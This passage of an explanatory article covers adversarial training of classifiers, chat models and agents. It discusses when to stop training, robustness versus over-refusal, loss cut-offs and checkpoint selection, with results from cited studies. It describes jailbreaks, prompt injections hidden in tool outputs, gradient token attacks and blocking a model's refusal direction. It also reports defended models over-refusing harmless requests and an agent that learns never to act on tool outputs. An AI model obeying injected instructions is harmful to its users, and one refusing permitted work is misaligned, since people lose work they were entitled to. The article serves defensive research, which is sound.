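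The best epoch to stop at also depends on whether the developer measures accuracy or attack success. In the paraphrase run, accuracy under the training attack peaked at epoch 50. But at epoch 20 the model classified only 72.3% of ordinary sentences correctly, so the attack had fewer correct answers to change. Among sentences that the model classified correctly before the attack, the attack succeeded on about 24% at epoch 20, 28% at epoch 50 and 33% at epoch 100. By that measure, the model was most robust at epoch 20, even though that was when it made the most mistakes on ordinary text.

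Validation should use new attacks generated against each checkpoint. Yoo and Qi collected TextFooler examples that had fooled ordinary BERT on long film reviews, and their adversarially trained BERT classified 94% of them correctly. When TextFooler attacked the new model directly, it still succeeded 66% of the time. Reusing saved attacks takes less compute, but it mostly measures whether the new classifier still makes the old one's mistakes.

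If the finished system has other defences, validation should include them. Yang and Liu also proposed a defence that adjusts a second prefix for each batch of test sentences. With that defence, the look-alike model's accuracy on paraphrases was 54.1%, 58.2% and 59.8% at the three checkpoints, so stopping early no longer helped against that attack.

### When does another round stop paying?

The text experiments above used models released in 2018 and 2019. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested much larger ones, with up to 11.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as spam detection and film-review sentiment. They first trained each classifier on 20,000 ordinary examples for three epochs, then repeated this round:

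1. Attack the current classifier and add 200 new attacked examples to a pool.
2. Train on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data.
3. Save a checkpoint.

The main training attack was a gradient-based search for ten disruptive tokens to append to the text. On several tasks, its success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on ordinary validation examples usually stayed the same or improved.

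Howe and colleagues therefore found no point at which more training made the classifiers less robust to this attack. But their runs were short. On the spam task they trained for up to about 60 rounds, or 60,000 examples, while Yang and Liu's models had seen about 138,000 ordinary sentences by epoch 20 and 692,000 by epoch 100. Each of Howe and colleagues' rounds also added attacks on the current classifier, which makes it harder for the classifier to succeed by memorising old ones. The two studies are compatible if overfitting appears only after much longer training, but nobody has run Howe and colleagues' procedure long enough to test this.

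In runs of this length, the decision to stop depends mostly on cost. The first five rounds can lower the attack success rate by more than 70 points, while all later rounds together can lower it by at most another 20. Even a small remaining success rate may matter if attackers can try many times.

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the developer trains the model for longer. For every model size they studied, doubling the training compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If the attacker's compute grows with the square root of the training compute, and each round takes about the same compute, then going from 5 rounds to 20 doubles the compute the attacker needs, but doubling it again takes a total of 80 rounds. The developer can stop when the next doubling isn't worth the training compute it would take.

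Training can still be worthwhile for the defender despite this comparison, because the defender trains once, while the attacker has to repeat its work for every text. Extra rounds are therefore easier to justify for a spam filter that receives millions of attacked messages than for a classifier that receives a few hundred.

The attacker may also change methods. Training against the gradient-based search steadily improved resistance to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text one token at a time, with no sign of levelling off. When the disruptive tokens appeared 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens appeared at the beginning, no model reliably resisted them. If validation shows that resistance doesn't carry over to a new kind of attack, the developer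 should add that attack to the training pool, because further rounds on the old one are unlikely to help.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but more compute overall, because each round took more. A developer with few attacked examples may therefore prefer a large model, while one with little compute may prefer a small model. However, Howe and colleagues found that without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not consistently more robust. Ehghaghi and colleagues' 2026 tests of Qwen2.5 chat models are consistent with this. The largest model resisted the gradient search better than the smallest, but was nearly as vulnerable to ready-made prompt templates.

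## When should adversarial training of a chat model or agent stop?

Adversarial training of a chat model or agent should stop when more of it would reduce usefulness more than it improves resistance to attacks. Developers have to measure both, because a model that refuses everything resists every attack. Recent methods mostly use a fixed training length instead of stopping when validation results start to worsen. They preserve usefulness through the loss function, the choice of checkpoint or the length of the run.

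The attacks take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to get a chat model to fulfil a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker targets an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a message in the user's inbox, and hopes the agent will follow it.

### What a defended model can lose

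A defended chat model or agent can become less useful, which developers measure in several ways:

- **over-refusal**, the refusal of harmless requests, especially ones that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process;
- **task completion**, the share of tasks that an agent finishes;
- **general benchmarks**, which test abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and coding.

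These measures can give conflicting results. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compared five defences for Llama 3 8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives attack success averaged over six kinds of jailbreak on 200 harmful requests, followed by three measures of usefulness. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered | Ordinary prompts answered | General accuracy |
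|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 10.9 | 98 | 98.9 | 61.2 |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 2.2 | 26 | 96.8 | 59.1 |
| Attacks on embeddings | 3.0 | 18 | 85.0 | 62.1 |
| Attacks on internal activations | 2.0 | 60 | 97.8 | 59.1 |
| Blocking one refusal mechanism | 1.8 | 70 | 96.5 | 60.8 |
| Blocking successive refusal mechanisms | 0.5 | 92 | 98.3 | 61.0 |

The five defences differ by only 2.5 points in attack success, but by 74 points in the share of suspicious-looking prompts they answer. General accuracy doesn't show this difference. The model trained on embedding attacks has the highest accuracy in the table, even though it refuses 82% of those prompts. The accuracy tests are multiple choice, so they hardly measure whether the model refuses.

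The second column comes from only 50 prompts, so the gap between 18% and 26% is four prompts and could be due to chance. The method in the last row also has an advantage, because Coalson and Hong designed it and its training data included 200 other prompts from the same collection.

### Why attack success alone rewards doing nothing

An agent that never uses a tool can't carry out an attacker's instruction, so its attack success rate is zero. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three figures together: the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate.

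Their results for a filter called PromptGuard 2 show why all three are needed. The filter replaces any tool output that it classifies as an injection with a short notice. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking, it reduced the attack success rate against the model Gemma 4 12B from 39.5% to 16.1%. But the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%, probably because the notice replaced information the agent needed.

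Training can have a similar effect, because it penalises the agent every time it follows an injected instruction in a tool output but gives it much less reason to follow legitimate ones. The agent can then learn the shortcut of reading tool outputs without ever acting on them. In one example, a user asks the agent to change a password, and the system emails a verification code. The undefended agent reads the code and finishes the job, but the defended agent asks the user for the code, even though the user told it to complete the task without help.

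Dhouib and colleagues tested Gemma on seven harmless tasks of this kind. The undefended model completed all seven, but after training with SecAlign++, an existing defence against prompt injection, it failed to complete four. The researchers chose the tasks to illustrate the problem, so these results are not an estimate of how often it happens.

Ordinary tool-use benchmarks can miss the shortcut too. SecAlign++ raised Gemma's score on WorkBench, a test of office tasks, from 55.9% to 66.0%, and changed its scores on four similar tests by two points or less. But on AgentDyn, where agents more often have to act on helpful instructions from third parties, its task completion rate without any attack fell from 61.7% to 45.6%.

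### Limiting each loss with a cut-off

Continuous adversarial training attacks the model's embeddings instead of searching for a jailbreak written in words, which would take far more compute. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write its objective as

$$\min_\theta\left\{-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y\mid \mathcal{E}(x)+\delta^*)}\;-\;\mathbb{E}\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\right\}$$

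Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a harmful reply and $\tilde y$ a refusal. $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the request's embeddings, and $\delta^*$ is the small change to them that makes the harmful reply most likely, approximated with ten gradient steps. The second term trains the model on ordinary instructions $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the first term.

The logarithm of the fraction splits into two losses. The "toward" loss, $-\log p_\theta(\tilde y\mid\cdot)$, falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The "away" loss, $\log p_\theta(y\mid\cdot)$, falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely.

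The toward loss can't fall below zero, because a probability can't exceed 1, but the away loss has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a harmful reply from 1% to 0.01% lowers the away loss by 4.6, as much as reducing the probability from 100% to 1%. Unless a limit is set, training can keep changing the model to suppress a reply that it would almost never give.

Fu and Wang use a cut-off $c$, a technique they take from Xhonneux and others, to weaken each loss once it is low enough:

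$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}\mathcal{L}' & \text{if } \mathcal{L}'\ge c\\[2pt] 0.999\,c+0.001\,\mathcal{L}' & \text{if } \mathcal{L}'<c\end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the original loss. (They print the two cases the other way round, which would weaken training while the loss is still high. They also swap the two replies in their definitions of the toward and away losses. Both are presumably misprints, since neither fits their objective.)

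Suppose the cut-off for the away loss is −3 and the loss falls from −3 to −7. The original loss improves by 4, but the version with the cut-off improves by only 0.004. Training therefore has almost no incentive to lower the away loss further, while the term for ordinary instructions keeps its full weight.

The run continues after the loss falls below the cut-off. Fu and Wang always train for 60 steps, each with 8 harmful requests and 56 ordinary instructions. They compute a new attack at every step, so if one pushes the loss back above the cut-off, training against it resumes at full strength, which couldn't happen if the cut-off ended the run.

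Their cut-offs are 1 for the toward loss and −3 for the away loss. These probably apply to per-token averages, because the total log probability of even a fairly likely 20-token reply is usually below −3. If so, training eases off when a typical token has a probability of about 0.37 in the refusal and about 0.05 in the harmful reply. The original cut-offs of 0.5 and −5 correspond to probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.007.

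Fu and Wang loosened the cut-offs because the original ones made the models much less useful. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to those of an older reference model, with a correction for length.

| Model | Before training | Original cut-offs (0.5, −5) | Looser cut-offs (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 23.6% | 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
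| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 52.5% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 41.8% |

The looser cut-offs made four models more useful, made no real difference to Llama 2 and lowered Llama 3.1's usefulness by seven points. Fu and Wang changed both cut-offs at once and compared only usefulness, so it is unclear which change mattered or how much resistance to attacks the models lost.

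Even with the looser cut-offs, all six models became much less useful. Training reduced the success rate of a gradient-based attack on Mistral from 74.6% to 7.4% (averaged over five attempts per prompt), but it also reduced the model's win rate from 91.0% to 15.8%. Much of this damage probably happens before the losses reach their cut-offs, when the technique has no effect.

Changing the objective made a larger difference for some models. Fu and Wang added a penalty that evens out the model's embedding matrix, and also reduced $\alpha$, the weight on the adversarial loss, from 0.5 to 0.1. Vicuna's win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while the gradient-based attack's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. But Llama 3.1's win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. Because both the penalty and $\alpha$ changed, the results don't isolate the penalty's effect.

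### Choosing a checkpoint by its resistance to saved attacks

Coalson and Hong's own method trains in rounds and saves a checkpoint after each one. They found that refusal in several chat models depends heavily on a single direction in the model's internal activations, which jailbreaks tend to suppress. In each round, their method finds the direction that currently controls refusal most strongly. It blocks this direction and all those from earlier rounds, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. After ten rounds, they choose a checkpoint as follows:

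1. Take 50 harmful prompts that play no part in the final test.
2. Write jailbreaks for them against the original model, using five kinds of attack.
3. Test every checkpoint on these saved jailbreaks and on the plain prompts.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest average attack success.

Reusing saved attacks saves a lot of compute. Writing jailbreaks took roughly 80% of the project's 5,200 GPU hours, compared with 6% for training, and writing new attacks on all ten checkpoints would have added to that. The selection also leaves out GCG, a gradient-based attack, because it takes the most compute.

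Testing every checkpoint on the same saved attacks also means the selection can't overfit to the outcomes of separate searches. A search for jailbreaks depends partly on luck, so a checkpoint might look robust only because the search against it missed attacks that would have worked.

But the saved attacks exploit the original model's weaknesses, and training can fix those while leaving a checkpoint vulnerable to new attacks, as happened with Yoo and Qi's BERT classifier.

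The final tests are some evidence against this. Coalson and Hong ran three attacks, including GCG, afresh against each of the five defended models, and none succeeded on more than 4% of requests for any model. The selected checkpoints had therefore learned to resist more than the old texts, although another checkpoint might have done better.

A test aimed at the refusal mechanism itself was harder to withstand. When Coalson and Hong searched the defended Llama 3 model for a refusal direction and blocked it, the model complied with 17% of harmful requests. An attacker needs access to the model's internals to do this, so it matters mainly for models that anyone can download. (The undefended model complied with 93% under the same test.)

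Averaging over attacks can also hide a weakness. On Gemma 2 9B, one attack still succeeded on 21.5% of requests, while the other five averaged about 1%. That attack, which rewrites requests in a fixed way, was among those used to select the checkpoint. Perhaps no checkpoint resisted it better, or perhaps one did but had a worse average. A developer who worries about the worst case could instead rank checkpoints by the success rate of the most successful attack on each.

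The averages are also noisy when few attacks succeed. If each of the 50 prompts gets one attempt with each of the five attacks and one with no attack, a checkpoint faces 300 attempts. A true success rate of 1% produces three successes on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so a checkpoint with two successes can't be distinguished from one with four. In a test on Gemma 2 2B, attack success fell from 54.8% to 1.2% by the seventh round, so the choice among the last few checkpoints would have depended largely on luck.

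### Where usefulness enters the choice

Coalson and Hong protect the model's usefulness during training, with a penalty that keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, is normally 1. Their selection rule has no condition on usefulness.

A test of different penalty weights on Gemma 2 2B shows how much the selection rule depends on the penalty. With no penalty, the average success rate of four attacks was 0.1%, but the model answered only 40.8% of harmless prompts. With a weight of 2, attack success was 1.8% and the model answered 94.5% of harmless prompts. If the developers had chosen the weight by lowest attack success, as they chose the checkpoint, they would have picked the version that refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

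The penalty doesn't always prevent over-refusal. Gemma 2 9B answered all 50 suspicious-looking prompts before training and 76% of them afterwards. Coalson and Hong also tried LoRA, which trained only about 5% as many parameters as the full model has. The model then answered an average of 94.4% of harmless prompts across two test sets, compared with 86.1% after full training. Because the two versions resisted attacks about equally well, picking the better one would have required a usefulness condition.

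Another option is to include usefulness in the selection score. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to respond to a jailbreak as they would to the plain request inside it. They tried several learning rates and ranked the resulting models by the harmonic mean

$$\frac{2sh}{s+h}$$

where $s$ is the share of jailbreaks that fail and $h$ is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. A model that refuses everything has $s = 100\%$ and $h = 0$, so it scores zero.

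This rules out the worst outcome but can still favour a model that refuses many harmless requests. Suppose one model blocks 97% of jailbreaks and answers 75% of harmless requests, while another blocks 85% and answers 83%. The first scores 84.6 and the second 84.0. A developer who required the model to answer at least 80% of harmless requests would choose the second.

Irpan and colleagues had this problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training reduced attack success on one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model answered an average of only 75.5% of prompts on two sets of harmless prompts designed to look harmful. They partly blame the selection score, because some other settings reduced helpfulness less, though they also improved safety less. They also didn't add training examples of harmless requests that look harmful, which is the usual remedy.

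Their test sets contained 3,108 jailbreak prompts but only 191 harmless ones. The 95% interval for attack success ran from 4.7% to 6.8%, while the one for harmless requests ran from 66.5% to 83.8%. With so few harmless prompts, a developer could miss a substantial loss of usefulness between two checkpoints. The tests also counted only refusals, so they couldn't detect answers that had become worse.

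### Should training last 313 steps or 625?

Dhouib and colleagues compared SecAlign++ training runs of 313 steps (5,008 examples in batches of 16) and 625 steps (about 10,000 examples). They chose the shorter run for their main comparison because the longer one reduced usefulness too much.

The table shows results after 313 steps, averaged over three seeds. It also includes RAISED, the paper's own method. "Nemotron" refers to Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The attacks were written in advance, without reference to the defended model.

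| Model and benchmark | Measure | Undefended | SecAlign++, 313 steps | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | Attack success | 11.7% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| | Tasks completed, no attack | 48.5% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | Attack success | 17.6% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| | Tasks completed, no attack | 25.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma, AgentDojo | Attack success | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
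| | Tasks completed, no attack | 84.5% | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | Attack success | 53.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| | Tasks completed, no attack | 61.7% | 45.6% | 60.0% |

On Nemotron, attack success rates were still 4.0% and 7.8% after 313 training steps. Training for 625 steps reduced both rates further but also lowered scores on several tests of general ability and tool use. When to stop therefore depends on whether the developer thinks reducing attack success by a few more percentage points is worth those losses.

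Gemma had much less to gain from longer training. After 313 steps, attacks on it already succeeded only about 1% of the time, and it had lost 7 points of task completion on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn. Further training mostly reduced its usefulness. An even shorter run might have kept more of that usefulness and still blocked most attacks.

Qwen3.8 27B showed the same trade-off between resistance and usefulness. Before any added defence, attacks against it succeeded 5.8% of the time on AgentDojo and 4.2% on AgentDyn, so more training could prevent at most about six successful attacks per hundred attempts.

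A single training length can't suit all three models. Dhouib and colleagues used the 313-step checkpoint throughout to compare the models at the same point, which is reasonable for a study but not for a developer who wants to deploy one of them.

The choice also affects how RAISED compares with SecAlign++. RAISED used 10,000 training examples, which is also 625 steps. On Nemotron, part of RAISED's lead in resistance may come from its longer run, since SecAlign++ also became more resistant with more steps. The original SecAlign++ recipe is longer still, with several passes through 51,000 examples of roughly 3,200 steps each. On Gemma, the short run probably makes SecAlign++ look more useful than the full recipe would.

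### Why longer training changes ordinary behaviour

SecAlign++ learns from pairs of responses to a text that contains an injection. The preferred response carries out the user's instruction, and the rejected one carries out the attacker's. The loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_w-\Delta_l]\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\Delta_w$ is the change in the log probability of the preferred response since training began, $\Delta_l$ is the same for the rejected response, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

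The loss depends only on the difference between the change in the preferred response's log probability and the change in the rejected response's. Suppose the first falls by 2 and the second by 9. The loss improves from 0.69 to 0.40, even though the model is now less likely to give the preferred response. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two log probabilities apart for as long as it runs.

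RAISED uses a target that the model can reach. A frozen copy of the original model completes tasks without injected text, and the trained model learns to match its next-token probabilities both with and without injected text. When the match is exact, the loss is zero and training no longer changes the model. The trained model also copies the original model's mistakes.

Dhouib and colleagues compared the objectives directly by training Gemma with each one on the same tool-use data. They then measured the KL divergence from the original model on 500 harmless questions that the original model had answered correctly.

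| Objective | KL divergence after 5,000 examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating fixed answers | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| Preference pairs | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Matching the original model (RAISED) | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |

Doubling the training data raised the divergence by 38% for fixed answers and 28% for preference pairs. RAISED's divergence also grew, but stayed less than a twentieth of either. Ordinary behaviour therefore keeps changing as training continues, but Dhouib and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the change causes the loss of usefulness. A developer could use the divergence as a warning between full tests, because measuring it requires only one set of saved answers.

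### Training in rounds

Attacks written before training become less informative as the model learns to resist them. Developers can generate new attacks against the current model, as Howe and colleagues did with their classifiers. The methods for chat models and agents differ in how often they generate new attacks.

| Method | What changes during training | What ends training |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous adversarial training | new attack on the embeddings at every step | 60 steps |
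| Coalson and Hong's method | another refusal direction blocked in each round | 10 rounds |
| Consistency training on output text | nothing, the jailbreaks are fixed | one pass through the data |
| SecAlign++, as Dhouib and colleagues ran it | nothing, the injections are fixed | one pass, 313 steps |
| RAISED | nothing, the injections are fixed | one pass, 625 steps |

Coalson and Hong set the number of rounds to ten after seeing that attack success on Gemma 2 2B fell until the seventh round, while usefulness stayed stable. In their later analysis of Llama 3, the first five refusal directions responded to harmful requests two to three times as strongly as to harmless ones, while the last five hardly responded at all. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds teach the model to refuse in ways that a single direction can't capture. If so, a direction that stops responding is not a reliable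 sign that training can end.

Renewing the attacks makes their success rate harder to interpret, because the attacks and the model change together. This is especially true in self-play, where the attacker is also a language model that learns from each round. If both models improve at the same pace, the success rate stays flat even though the defended model is becoming more robust. The rate can also fall because the attacker is stuck repeating one trick, when other attacks would still work.

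The invented figures below show how a developer could separate these effects.

| Measure | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of new attacks written against the current model | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Success of saved attacks from round 1 | 40% | 12% | 20% |
| Success of a separate attack method, run afresh each time | 55% | 42% | 33% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 92% | 88% | 71% |

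The third row shows that the third round improved resistance by nine points against an attack method not used in training, although the first row suggests that the round achieved nothing. But the model also became more vulnerable to the attacks from round 1 and refused many more harmless requests. A developer who wanted at least 85% of harmless requests answered would keep the model from round 2.

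The separate attack method has to use the same starting prompts and number of attempts each time, and it must not learn from earlier rounds. Otherwise its success rates have the same problem as those in the first row. Saved attacks are a fixed test, but any that enter the training data no longer measure how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks. The developer should therefore set some aside before the first round, along with a fixed set of harmless requests.
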